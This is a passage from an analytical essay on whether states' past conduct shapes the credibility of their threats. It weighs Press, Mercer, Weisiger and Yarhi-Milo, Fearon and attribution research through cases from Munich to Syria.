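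The change between 1938 and 1939 is less useful for choosing between the theories, because both would predict greater German confidence in 1939. Germany's military position had improved. It had taken over the rest of the Czech lands and the Czech army's equipment, and it was about to sign a pact with the Soviet Union. Britain and France had also added Munich to their record of concessions.

Suh objects that Press changes his theory. It began as a claim about the real balance of power, but to explain Hitler in 1938, Press has to use the balance as Hitler perceived it. The revised version makes more sense, because leaders can act only on the balance they perceive, but it is also harder to disprove. If a scholar infers from Hitler's disregard of Allied threats that he thought the Allies weak, the theory cannot fail. Press needs separate evidence of what Hitler thought of Allied forces, just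 as Mercer needs separate evidence of what an observer wanted.

Perceptions of the balance also differed between countries. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy 2008) argues that British leaders thought the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis of 1936, and that they made concessions to gain time to rearm. In 1938 many German generals and British ministers therefore each thought the other side was stronger. Predictions of either government's decisions based on a count of divisions and aircraft would have been wrong.

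### "I saw them at Munich"

Hitler supplied the best-known evidence for the past actions theory. On 22 August 1939 he spoke to his military commanders about his plans for Poland (Zoryan Institute, *Hitler and the Armenian Genocide*, 1985). He dismissed the British and French threats, calling his enemies worms and saying that he had seen them at Munich. He appears to be judging their credibility by their past conduct, which Press says leaders do not do.

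Press argues that Hitler dismissed the threats because the balance had moved in Germany's favour, not because of the view expressed in his insult. Much of the speech supports this reading. Hitler told the commanders that British rearmament was at an early stage, that Britain could send only a few divisions to the continent, that France was short of men, that a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east, and that an attack from France's Maginot Line was impossible. The timing also supports Press, since Hitler already thought during the Sudeten crisis, before the Munich conference, that Britain and France were unready and unlikely to fight.

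But a belief that Hitler already held could have grown stronger at Munich. He also said in the speech that Britain and France had no outstanding personalities, which is a remark about character rather than armaments. No official transcript exists, and the surviving accounts differ. In one that reached the American journalist Louis Lochner, Hitler adds that the British and French prime ministers will be too cowardly to attack, which makes the inference from Munich explicit. The Nuremberg prosecutors did not submit that version as evidence, so it is weak support.

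Hitler was also trying to reassure German generals who might still fear a war with the West. That is a reason to discount the remark as evidence of his own thinking, but it applies equally to what he said about divisions and blockades. If he chose the remark to reassure the generals, he presumably expected them to find the record persuasive.

Most plausibly, Hitler relied mainly on the balance of power and gave some weight to Munich. That contradicts the claim that leaders never use past conduct, but it does little to weaken the claim that power and interests matter most.

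The remark is also awkward for Mercer, because Hitler attributed an adversary's concession to the adversary's character. Mercer could reply that Hitler did not welcome the concession. Hitler complained after Munich that Chamberlain had deprived him of a triumphal entry into Prague, and if he had wanted a war in 1938, Mercer's rule would predict that he blamed the men who prevented it.

Hitler's forecast was wrong in any case. Britain and France declared war on 3 September, although they could do little to save Poland. He was right about their power in the short term, but he underestimated how much they thought was at stake.

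### Soviet threats against Berlin

West Berlin was an enclave deep inside communist East Germany, with American, British and French garrisons that Soviet forces could easily have overwhelmed. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers agree within six months to make it a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city. He did not sign when the six months ended. At Vienna in June 1961 he renewed the threat to the new American president, John F. Kennedy, with a deadline at the end of the year, but he dropped that deadline too in October.

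The past actions theory predicts that Western leaders would take each Soviet threat less seriously than the one before. Press found in American and British archives that Soviet credibility instead grew between 1958 and 1962. Western leaders judged Soviet threats by the Soviet Union's growing forces and by what Khrushchev stood to gain. They did not judge them by Soviet behaviour, even though they worried constantly about their own reputations.

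These cases distinguish between the theories better than the 1939 cases do, because the Soviet record was getting worse while Soviet power was increasing. The rise in credibility still does not prove that the lapsed threats had no effect, since they could have lowered credibility by less than other factors raised it.

Suppose that Western leaders at first give a Soviet threat a 0.20 chance of being genuine, or odds of 0.25. Over the next few years, three threats lapse. Each lapse halves the odds, but after each one the Soviet Union adds enough missiles and bombers to triple them. The odds therefore rise by half each time, and the estimate climbs from 0.20 to 0.27, 0.36 and then 0.46. Although credibility rises throughout, the record of lapses has a large effect, because without it the final estimate would have been 0.87.

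Harvey and Mitton object that Press, in refuting the past actions theory, refutes a position that almost nobody holds. They know of no prominent deterrence theorist who claims that past behaviour is the only source of credibility. The trend over Berlin is strong evidence against that claim, but it cannot rule out a theory in which leaders consider power, interests and past behaviour together.

Press's case against the mixed theory has to rely on what leaders said, or did not say, in private. If officials spent hours discussing whether Khrushchev would act and hardly mentioned that he had failed to act before, they probably gave his record little weight. But they might instead have left it out because everyone already knew it. That explanation is less convincing for a long crisis, because an official who wanted a firmer line would have had good reason to point out that Khrushchev had been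 bluffing.

The Soviet record was also not as bad as a list of missed deadlines suggests. George and Smoke (1974) note that the ultimatum of 1958 was ambiguous, since one passage implied that the six months might be a deadline only for starting negotiations. Khrushchev gave the same interpretation privately two days later, and his deputy Anastas Mikoyan gave it publicly in January. By the following summer the Western powers were negotiating with him about Berlin. A careful reader of the record might have concluded that Khrushchev had successfully used deadlines to obtain talks, rather than that he had been caught bluffing.

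In August 1961, the East Germans built the Berlin Wall with Khrushchev's backing. An official history published by the CIA calls this the climax of nearly three years of crisis. Khrushchev had not carried out his threat against the Western garrisons, but he had shown that he would take a drastic step in Berlin. Someone who judged him by all his conduct, and not just by whether he carried out his ultimatums, could have become more worried after 1961 for reasons unrelated to missiles.

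### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers on the Executive Committee had to decide whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or apply pressure more gradually. Many of them expected Khrushchev to retaliate by moving against Berlin. The blog post *Cuban Missile Crisis and Credibility* (2013) summarises Press's finding that American policymakers unanimously judged Soviet credibility to be very high, although the Soviets had bluffed several times.

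"Unanimous" is too strong. On 19 October, in a meeting Kennedy recorded, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, disagreed that an attack on Cuba would lead the Soviets to take Berlin. He thought they would push harder there if the United States did nothing. But LeMay was in a minority, and the general level of concern is hard to explain if the Americans were judging Khrushchev by his deadlines.

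*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), which uses Kennedy's recordings to trace the reasoning of the committee's main members, gives Press some independent support. It finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial predictor of American choices. That feasibility depended on Soviet power, which the members had to assess from Soviet forces at the time.

The claim that Soviet credibility rose with Soviet strength oversimplifies the role of power. The United States had 203 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 36, and its bombers carried about 3,100 warheads to the Soviets' 392. American officials had earlier feared a much larger Soviet force. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972), intelligence estimates had fallen steadily during 1960, but the incoming Kennedy administration still could not rule out that the Soviets had an intercontinental missile force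 and were building many more missiles. By late 1961 the Americans knew they were far ahead. If credibility followed the overall nuclear balance, Soviet credibility should then have fallen.

Press's theory can accommodate this if the Soviets' ability to destroy some American cities mattered, rather than whether they had as many weapons as the United States. The Soviets also had a large advantage in conventional forces around Berlin. Both points are reasonable, but a scholar who can choose between the nuclear balance, the conventional balance and the ability to retaliate at all will usually find one that changed as the theory predicts. The theory is harder to test unless it specifies in advance which kind of power leaders will consider.

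Some evidence suggests that Kennedy also thought about Khrushchev's character. *Coercive Diplomacy* treats Kennedy's image of Khrushchev as decisive in his choice of a blockade over an immediate attack. It quotes Robert Kennedy, who reported that his brother believed from the start that Khrushchev was rational and intelligent, and would change course if he had enough time and saw American determination. If so, the president relied on a judgement of Khrushchev's disposition for his most important choice.

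Robert Kennedy does not say what the judgement was based on. It may have been based partly on Khrushchev's retreats over Berlin, or it may have been little more than an assumption that Khrushchev weighed costs and benefits. Any leader must assume this about an adversary before using Press's calculation.

Kennedy blockaded Cuba, Khrushchev removed the missiles, and the Soviets left Berlin alone. Khrushchev's record of abandoned deadlines would have predicted this outcome fairly well, and Kennedy's advisers might have been less anxious if they had used it. But Kennedy did not bomb or invade Cuba, the acts that worried his advisers most, so no one knows how Khrushchev would have responded to them.

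### Leaders who fear for their own reputations

Press noticed an inconsistency in these cases, in a passage of his book quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*. Leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions when assessing its credibility still assume that the enemy will judge them by their own. American officials who paid little attention to Khrushchev's missed deadlines still thought that any American retreat from Berlin would convince him they were weak.

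If Press is right about how leaders reason, these fears are mistaken, and he concludes that countries should not fight to build a reputation for credibility. But it would be odd for so many experienced officials to misunderstand reasoning that they practise themselves. In a crisis, they want to know what the adversary will do this week, and its forces are a good guide to that. When they consider retreating themselves, they may be worrying about the challenges this will invite over the next ten years. Press's evidence does not show that this worry is unfounded.

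The American Conservative suggests that leaders regard opposing governments as inherently more aggressive and irrational than their own. A leader who saw Khrushchev this way would take his threats seriously whether or not he had carried out the last one. Soviet credibility would then rest partly on a belief about Soviet character, which is closer to Mercer's explanation than to Press's.

### Soviet lessons from American retreats

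In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Ted Hopf examines what Soviet leaders learned from American successes and defeats in the Third World, where the United States had often intervened mainly to impress Moscow. The defeats included Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua. If commitments were as closely connected as American strategists feared, Soviet leaders should have concluded from these losses that the United States would also give way in Europe or Japan. Hopf finds that they drew few such lessons, and he argues that the American policy was unnecessary and counterproductive.

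Hopf's evidence complements Press's because it concerns how an adversary judged the United States, which is what American leaders worried about. It also covers a longer period. But Hopf relied largely on the public statements and writings of Soviet leaders and experts, who had reasons to shape what they said. For example, they might have avoided boasting that the United States was finished so as not to provoke an American military build-up.

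Press would explain the finding by the stakes. The United States had slight interests in Angola and vital ones in West Germany, so its retreat from Angola was almost no evidence of what it would do in West Germany. Mercer would say that Soviet leaders welcomed the retreats and therefore attributed them to circumstances. An even-handed observer who did judge states by their past conduct could also have reached the Soviet conclusion by allowing for the difference in stakes. Hopf's study is strong evidence against the fear that a retreat anywhere damages credibility everywhere, but it does not show which of these explanations is right.

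The chapter titles on the publisher's page for Hopf's book show that not all his results counted against deterrence theory. He describes the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 as a boon for the theory, but also as proof that it needed expanding. He calls the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 sufficient, but unnecessary and inferior. This implies that Soviet observers learned something from American firmness there, even if the United States could have taught it by better means.

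### Where Press and Mercer part

Although Press and Mercer both reject wars fought for reputation, their predictions agree only for some kinds of conduct.

| Past conduct | Mercer's prediction | Press's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary threatened and backed down | Little effect on its next threat | No effect on its next threat |
| An adversary threatened and carried it out | Its next threat may be more credible | No effect on its next threat |
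| An ally failed to keep a promise | Its next promise may be less credible | No effect on its next promise |

In each case, Press would expect a change if the episode altered the actor's power or interests, for example by destroying much of its army.

Mercer and Press therefore both expect Khrushchev's lapsed deadlines to do Soviet credibility little harm. Mercer argues that Western leaders welcomed each lapse and explained it by Khrushchev's circumstances, while Press argues that they did not consult his record. The Berlin and Cuban crises are evidence against the past actions theory, but they provide little basis for choosing between these two explanations.

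A better test would use an adversary that had stood firm in the past but now had little power or little at stake. Mercer would expect observers to keep fearing it, and Press would expect them to relax. None of Press's main cases is like this, because in each one the observers faced an adversary that had mostly given way in the past.

One of Kennedy's remarks slightly favours Mercer. In the meeting at which LeMay disagreed with him, the president compared a possible Soviet seizure of Berlin to events in Hungary in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. He used a ruthless Soviet act from six years earlier to forecast the next one, while the more recent retreats over Berlin, on Press's evidence, counted for little, which fits the asymmetry Mercer describes. But Kennedy may only have meant that a Western attack elsewhere would again give the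 Soviets an opportunity, which would be a point about circumstances. Historians cannot tell from the archives what he would have expected if the Soviets had had the same forces but had not crushed the Hungarian uprising, whereas experimenters can vary an adversary's record while holding its power and stakes constant.

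## The view that past conduct matters by changing beliefs about interests

Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that a country's commitments are interdependent. He writes that the United States has to react to a challenge in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe its promise to react in another. He thought it would be bad if Europeans or Asians considered Americans cowardly, but far worse if Soviet leaders did, because deterrence depends on what the adversary expects.

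His best-known example is deliberately far-fetched. If the United States let the Soviets have California, it could not convince them that it would fight for Oregon, Florida or Maine. He jokes that if it then fought when they reached for Texas, they could sue for breach of promise. These places all belong to the same class, the American homeland, and a government that gives up one gives others reason to doubt that it will defend the rest.

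The example doesn't show that a retreat from a distant island would put California in doubt. Schelling thought that governments could extend the class by treaties and public declarations, but he doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as fully as with Britain. He also warned that a congressional resolution for every small territory would "cheapen the currency". He still valued reputation very highly. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2016) quotes his judgement that the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea was "undoubtedly worth it" for its effect on Soviet expectations.

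Most scholars who defend reputation today make a more limited claim. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that deterrence theory does not require lessons from the past to outweigh the particulars of a new dispute. They expect a retreat to matter most in disputes like the one in which it happened. Harvey and Mitton cite a similar argument by George Downs and Michael Jones, who held that a NATO failure in Kosovo would not seriously damage the credibility of the alliance's promises to Western Europe. The states with reason to worry would be small ones that thought NATO valued them about as much as the state it had abandoned.

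In this narrower version, observers use a country's retreat to estimate how much it cares about a certain kind of stake or how much it fears a fight.

### How a demand separates opponents

In the formal argument, a challenger does not know how painful the defender would find a war. A larger demand gains the challenger more if the defender gives way, but it makes the defender more likely to fight. Whatever the challenger demands, some defenders would accept and others would refuse, so later challengers can learn about the defender from its reply.

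Suppose the defender's losses from fighting are equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A defender that fights keeps its land, so it fights when its losses would be smaller than the value of the land demanded. The challenger loses 20 in any war. If it demands land worth 40, the chance of war is 0.4 and the chance of a concession is 0.6, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20 = 16. Demanding 30 or 50 would yield only 15.

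If the defender gives way, everyone learns that its losses from fighting would be at least 40, and if it fights, that they are below 40. The table shows how a second challenger, which would also lose 20 in a war, should treat the defender in a similar dispute.

| Defender's record | Its possible losses from fighting | Challenger's best demand | Chance of war | Challenger's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
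| None | 0 to 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 16 |
| Gave way | 40 to 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Fought | 0 to 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A defender that gave way is more likely to face a demand than one that fought, and the demand will be four times as large. If a challenger loses 5 by making any threat, no challenger will threaten the defender that fought, and the one that gave way will be the most attractive target of the three.

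The calculation assumes that the defender's losses would be similar in both disputes. If a war over the second piece of land would be fought on different terrain or for a different purpose, the first reply may provide no evidence about the second, in which case the challenger's expected gain is again 16. The example also assumes that the defender decides each dispute on its merits and never fights just to look tougher than it is.

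Press's theory could accurately describe how the second challenger reasons. The challenger's ministers would estimate what the defender stands to lose and decide on that basis. They might never mention the first dispute, even though their estimate came from it.

### Why Press might have missed the effect

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main objection to Press is that past conduct matters by changing beliefs about interests. Press treats past actions as a rival explanation to power and interests, but leaders cannot observe an adversary's interests directly and have to estimate them partly from what it has done. Press acknowledged in his book that if leaders did use an adversary's record to assess its interests, that would be evidence for reputation. In his case studies, however, he mostly looks for leaders who justify a prediction by citing past conduct, and a leader who has already used that conduct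 to judge the adversary's interests has no need to cite it.

They also think Press looked at the wrong time. Everyone knows a country's record before a crisis starts, so a potential challenger will use it when deciding whether to start one. Once the crisis is under way, leaders concentrate on fresh information from troop movements and negotiations.

*Revisiting Reputation* uses the Falklands as its main example. According to the paper, Argentine leaders discussed Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia only before the invasion of April 1982. While the British task force was sailing south, they kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but said little about why they thought so. A historian who studied only those weeks would find leaders talking about interests, as Press predicts.

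Most historians of the war also think that the junta wanted to distract Argentines from troubles at home. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept this, but argue that the junta would probably not have invaded if it had expected Britain to fight. The case also shows that such inferences can be narrow. Costa Méndez, the Argentine foreign minister, had drawn a conclusion about Britain's attachment to its colonies and wrongly applied it to the Falklands. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write that the Argentines discovered after the invasion that the British did not think of the islands as a colony.

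Both objections are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to disprove. If an adversary's record can influence leaders who don't mention it during a crisis, a critic needs other evidence against the theory, such as the growth of Western fears over Berlin while Khrushchev's deadlines were lapsing.

### What America's adversaries concluded

Harvey and Mitton looked for the effect in American confrontations with weaker states after the Cold War. They distinguish a reputation formed within one long crisis from a general reputation that an adversary carries over from other crises. The Bosnian war is an example of the first kind. NATO had repeatedly backed down or stopped bombing early. In September 1995, after several days of heavy air strikes, NATO paused the bombing for talks, but the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić still refused to pull his heavy weapons back from Sarajevo. NATO resumed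 bombing on 5 September, and Mladić gave way nine days later.

Harvey and Mitton conclude that NATO had to re-establish its reputation before its threats could work. They may be right, but the resumed bombing also destroyed things Mladić needed. Press could explain his retreat by the damage already done and NATO's obvious power to carry out its threat of more.

Kosovo is better evidence that lessons carry over from one crisis to another. In late 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, that he faced massive bombing. Milošević replied that he was sure the bombing would be "very polite". NATO bombed for 78 days before he gave in. Harvey and Mitton attribute his initial confidence partly to the limited air campaign in Bosnia and a series of ultimatums that NATO had let lapse. They add that he had other reasons to hold out, including Kosovo's symbolic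 importance to Serbs.

Saddam Hussein drew on a longer record when he predicted that the United States in 2003 would rely on air strikes, as it had in 1998, or at worst invade without going to Baghdad, as in 1991. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote his remark that every strong man has an Achilles heel, which he illustrated with the American withdrawal from Lebanon after the killing of marines in 1983. This is hard to reconcile with Mercer's theory, because Saddam surely welcomed the withdrawal, yet he attributed it to a lasting American weakness and used it to predict what the Americans would do elsewhere.

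Harvey and Mitton most wanted to explain the Syrian case, because sceptics about reputation had been so prominent in the debate over it. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". The Syrian army then used them repeatedly without an American response, until an attack on Ghouta in August 2013 killed about 1,400 people. Obama threatened air strikes, and President Assad agreed to give up his declared stockpile under a deal arranged with Russia. The United States had few interests in Syria, so Harvey and Mitton argue that the threat worked because earlier American interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq left Assad and his Russian backers unsure that limited strikes would stay limited.

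Harvey and Mitton use America's record to explain both Assad's defiance before August and his compliance in September. They say he first relied on America's aversion to casualties and then feared its habit of extending air campaigns. Both ideas are plausible, but they imply opposite behavior. Harvey and Mitton concede that scholars can explain any outcome afterwards unless they specify in advance how much weight each factor carries.

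### Disputes from 1816 to 2001

To look beyond individual cases, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the theory on 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute against the other. They counted only the disputes that others started against a country, because a country that has recently backed down may start one itself to restore its image. Including those disputes would have made its own aggression look like a penalty for weakness.

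They wanted to use only conduct from which observers would draw a clear lesson, so they left out defeats, compromises and stalemates. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 militarily, but it had shown a good deal of resolve by fighting a stronger opponent. A country acquired a bad record if it yielded in a dispute without using force. It acquired a good one if it won, which in these data nearly always means that it used force and achieved all its aims, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

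Each act scored 1 in the following year and 0.1 less in every year after that, so it stopped counting after a decade. The authors assumed this decline, though they also tried other rates. They controlled for the two countries' shares of world military and economic capabilities, how democratic the less democratic one was, whether they were neighbours or allies, and whether either was a major power. They also controlled for the number of disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years, because a country that is often in disputes has more chances to yield and faces more challenges anyway.

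| Target's recent conduct | Compared with | Chance of being challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | No yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| Yielded last year, counting only challengers that were not party to that dispute | No yielding in ten years | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded last year over territory | No territorial yielding in ten years | More than 15 times as high, for new territorial challenges |
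| No victory in ten years | Won a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

The results for yielding were fairly robust. Without controlling for past disputes, a target that had yielded was more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged, so some of the apparent penalty came from dispute-prone countries facing more challenges in general. The remaining effect held with a different list of crises, and with a measure that scored each country by its balance of retreats and victories across all its recent disputes.

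This doubling still starts from a small number, since the list averages about 13 disputes a year worldwide, and in most years most countries faced no challenge from most others. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that yielding had a slightly larger effect than having a full autocracy in a pair of countries rather than two full democracies. The effect was smaller than those of many traditional measures of power, and much smaller than that of being neighbours.

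The result for victory deserves less weight because it depends on one adjustment. The effect was close to zero until the analysis controlled for the target's past disputes. A sensible explanation in the paper is that countries involved in many disputes win more often and are also challenged more often, so the two effects cancel out without that control.

Territorial retreats had a far larger effect on territorial challenges than other retreats did, whose effect was small and just short of statistical significance. Disputes about a country's regime showed a similar pattern, but disputes about its policies did not, perhaps because policy disputes are so varied. This supports the idea that challengers look for similar cases. But the fifteenfold figure does not show a general penalty for backing down, because a country that has given up one piece of land may have other frontiers that its neighbours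 dispute.

The study also found no significant difference between countries whose leader had yielded and was still in office and those where that leader had gone. Challengers seem to have judged something that outlasted the leader, perhaps a national reputation, an enduring interest or a weak army.

### Which results count against whom

If credibility depends only on present power and interests, as Press argues, a retreat should not affect the risk of a challenge once a study controls for both. The results for yielding contradict this. They undercut his advice against fighting to protect credibility, but not his archival findings about crises.

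Press can explain the result for victory more easily. A country that has just won a war has shown that its army is effective, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that it may gain a reputation for strength as much as for resolve. Press would expect challengers to avoid such a country because of its strength.

The deterrent effect of victory fits Mercer's theory, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note, although he wrote that victory does not guarantee a reputation for resolve among observers who want to think a state irresolute. The penalty for yielding counts against his theory, since he expects adversaries to learn nothing from a retreat.

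The psychological half of Mercer's theory could still be right if challengers explained a retreat entirely by circumstances, such as an empty treasury, and expected those circumstances to last. The study records only who challenged whom, so it cannot rule this out. Even then, Mercer's advice that governments can safely retreat would be wrong.

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler describe the newer books on the subject as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. Yarhi-Milo, who helped write the 2015 study, is hardly a neutral judge of this. But the three also say that scholars still lack a full explanation of how observers draw their inferences.

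### Weakness that everyone can see

The sceptics' best reply is that yielding may result from circumstances other governments already know about. A country that gives way because it is weak will usually still be weak next year. Other governments can see that weakness and would challenge the country whether or not it had yielded. Similarly, a country may have given up a province because, as everyone already knew, it had little use for it.

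This could produce a large effect. Suppose that a quarter of all countries are weak and that everyone knows which ones. Each year a weak country has an 8 per cent chance of being challenged and a strong one has a 2 per cent chance. When challenged, weak countries yield 60 per cent of the time and strong ones 10 per cent. About 89 per cent of the countries that yield in a given year will be weak. Countries that yielded will face an average 7.3 per cent chance of a challenge the next year, against 3.4 per cent for those that did not. The ratio is slightly more than two, about what Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found, even though nobody in the example learned anything from a retreat.

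Their controls would remove this difference if they measured weakness well. The capabilities index, which combines population, industry and military resources, is adequate for telling Russia from Serbia but less suited to telling the weakened Russia of 1909 from the Russia of 1914. The controls for stakes are weaker still. Whether two countries are neighbours or allies has some bearing on what they dispute, but it does not show how much the target wants to keep a particular province.

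Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer part of this objection with a regression that includes fixed effects for each pair of countries. In effect, it compares each pair with itself over time, to see whether the target faced more challenges in the years after it had yielded than in other years. Anything about the pair that never changed, such as a mountain frontier or a permanently small army, therefore can't explain a difference between those years. In the example above, a weak country has an 8 per cent chance of being challenged both before and after it yields, so the test would find no effect. In the real data, yielding remained a significant predictor of challenges.

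Permanent weakness therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but temporary weakness still could be. A country whose army is in poor condition for eight years may yield in the second year and face new challenges in the third and fourth, all because its army is weak. The fixed effects would not remove this effect, because the weakness comes and goes within the period studied. The effect would also fade over roughly the decade that the test allows for a reputation to fade. The test also has to leave out every pair of countries that never had a dispute, so it cannot show whether a retreat would bring in a challenger that had never threatened the target before.

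The difference between kinds of dispute is stronger evidence for the paper's view. A country with a weak army should attract challenges of every sort, whatever it had yielded over, but yielding over other matters had little effect on territorial challenges. General weakness does not explain this very well. Low stakes might explain it, if the country had never cared much about its outlying land and its neighbours had always known this. The lack of any difference after a leader's departure does not help to decide between reputation and circumstances, because a new leader inherits the army and the provinces along with the reputation.

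A government deciding whether to resist needs to know which explanation is right. If challengers learn from retreats, resisting now may prevent a challenge later. If they are responding to a weakness they can already see, people will die in the fighting and the weakness will remain, so the government would do better to spend the money on its army.

### Who chooses to enter a crisis

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, gives a further reason why a good reputation might be hard to see in a crisis. Challengers choose which crises to enter based partly on what they already believe about the defender, so a country known to be firm will mostly face challengers that want something badly enough to risk war.

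Suppose ten states would like to take territory from a defender's ally. Seven are opportunists that would withdraw if the defender mobilised, and three would fight regardless. If the defender has a reputation for abandoning its friends, all ten make threats. The defender mobilises each time, seven withdraw, and it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the defender has a reputation for firmness, six of the opportunists make no threat. The seventh withdraws and the other three states fight, so the defender succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. A scholar who studied only crises would conclude that a firm reputation made mobilisation less effective, when it had prevented six of the ten crises.

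Fearon uses this argument to explain a disagreement over how often threats succeed. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which a defender issued a threat on behalf of another state, and judged the threat successful in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of these cases as genuine tests and found at most two successes. Lebow and Stein had excluded cases in which one side did not seem serious. Fearon points out that this would remove many of the opportunists, who are the challengers that threats can stop.

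*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in four steps: the challenger decides whether to threaten, the defender whether to mobilise, the challenger whether to act, and the defender whether to fight. Leaders who make a show of force and then back down suffer politically at home, so the less determined ones tend to drop out along the way. Facts known before the crisis, such as an alliance, should therefore discourage challenges, but the challengers who remain should be harder to stop. Facts that emerge during the crisis should make the defender's threat more likely to succeed.

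Fearon tested this on Huth and Russett's 58 cases. After he controlled for other factors, threats on behalf of allies were more likely to fail, as predicted. Trade did not fit the prediction, because defenders that traded more with the threatened state were both more willing to fight for it and more successful in deterring attack. He suggests that, if this result is not an accident, challengers may have overlooked the importance of trade.

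The same cases suggest a different reading of power from Press's. In 19 of them, the balance of quickly mobilisable forces favoured the defender by more than the average, and the defender's threat succeeded in 16 of those. Fearon doubts that this was because the challengers had suddenly realised they were weak. He thinks weak states avoid a strong state's vital interests and probe where its commitment is uncertain, as Guatemala did with Britain over Belize, so a show of determination is often enough to stop them. Power matters a great deal in this account, but much of its effect comes through influencing which disputes states are willing to start.

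Selection may also explain why Costa Méndez, Milošević and Saddam Hussein all drew the wrong conclusion from their adversary's record. If they had been right, Britain or the United States would have given way without much fighting, and historians would have paid less attention. Famous wars are therefore a poor sample for judging how often such inferences succeed.

The sceptics can also use Fearon's work. Huth had found that a defender's threats failed more often if it had bullied the same challenger or given way to it in their previous crisis. Fearon noticed that Huth was comparing these defenders with ones that had no previous crisis with the challenger. Threats failed in 2 of the 18 cases without an earlier crisis and in 18 of the 40 with one. Among those 40, Fearon could not reliably tell apart the effects of bullying, giving way and firm but flexible bargaining. Differences as large as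 those he found would arise by chance about one time in three.

He concludes that having had an earlier crisis mattered, but finds only weak evidence that the defender's conduct in it did. Two states that have already had one crisis evidently have something that both are willing to run risks for. Even a defender that eventually gave way had resisted at first, which is more than many states would have done. The defender's conduct may still have had an effect that could not be detected with so few cases.

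The 2015 study could have had the same fault, because many of its countries that had not yielded for ten years had not been in any dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore repeated the analysis on targets that had been in at least one. The effect of yielding was smaller than in their simplest comparison, but still substantial. They also excluded the challenger to which the country had yielded, the one most likely to have an unfinished quarrel with it, and this produced the increase of about 60 per cent. That figure reflects what other countries learn from a retreat better than the doubling does, though it may still include the effect of some temporary weakness that those countries could see for themselves.

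## Whether observers explain hostile acts and concessions differently

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures show which countries faced challenges after a retreat, but not how the challengers explained the retreat. Mercer's theory is that observers attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its concessions to pressure. He drew on experimental psychology, where two better-known claims about how people explain behaviour resemble his. Either could be true even if his were false, so evidence for them does not necessarily support his theory.

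### Two neighbouring claims

The first is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to give too much weight to character, whoever is acting. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked what each writer really thought of him, on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour). When students believed the writers had chosen their own side, their ratings of the two groups of writers differed by about 42 points. When they believed someone else had assigned the side, the ratings still differed by about 21 points, even though an assigned essay is a poor guide to its writer's opinions.

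The other is the actor–observer asymmetry, which Jones proposed with Richard Nisbett in 1971. The claim is that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's by character. For example, a student who fails an exam would blame the questions, while the tutor would blame the student.

| Claim | What it compares | Likely explanation of an adversary's retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | The weight people give to character and the weight it deserves | Character |
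| Actor–observer asymmetry | Other people's acts and one's own | Character |
| Mercer's claim | An adversary's unwelcome acts and its welcome ones | Circumstances |

Mercer needs the observer's wishes to be strong enough to overcome either of the first two tendencies.

### Malle's meta-analysis

For decades, textbooks presented the actor–observer asymmetry as an established fact. Bertram Malle (2006), in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, combined the results of 173 published studies and found an average effect close to zero, ranging from −0.016 to 0.095 standard deviations depending on how he measured it. The effect fell to zero once he corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

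The average combines opposite results for good and bad events. People explained others' conduct by character more than their own conduct when the event was negative, but explained their own by character more when it was positive.

This could arise without any bias about adversaries, although it looks like support for Mercer. Suppose people explain others' acts by character half the time, whether the acts are good or bad, but explain their own good acts by character 60 per cent of the time and their own bad acts 40 per cent of the time. They then blame others' character more than their own for bad events and credit it less for good events, and the two differences cancel out, as Malle found. In this example, the bias is entirely in how people explain their own acts.

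Testing Mercer's claim requires comparing how observers explain the welcome and unwelcome acts of the same adversary. But most participants in these studies explained the conduct of strangers, friends or fellow students, whom they had no reason to fear.

### Rival groups

Thomas Pettigrew came closer to Mercer's claim in *The Ultimate Attribution Error* (1979). He argued that prejudiced people explain a disliked group's bad acts by its character and explain away its good ones. They may credit a good act to luck, the situation, unusual effort, or an exceptional individual.

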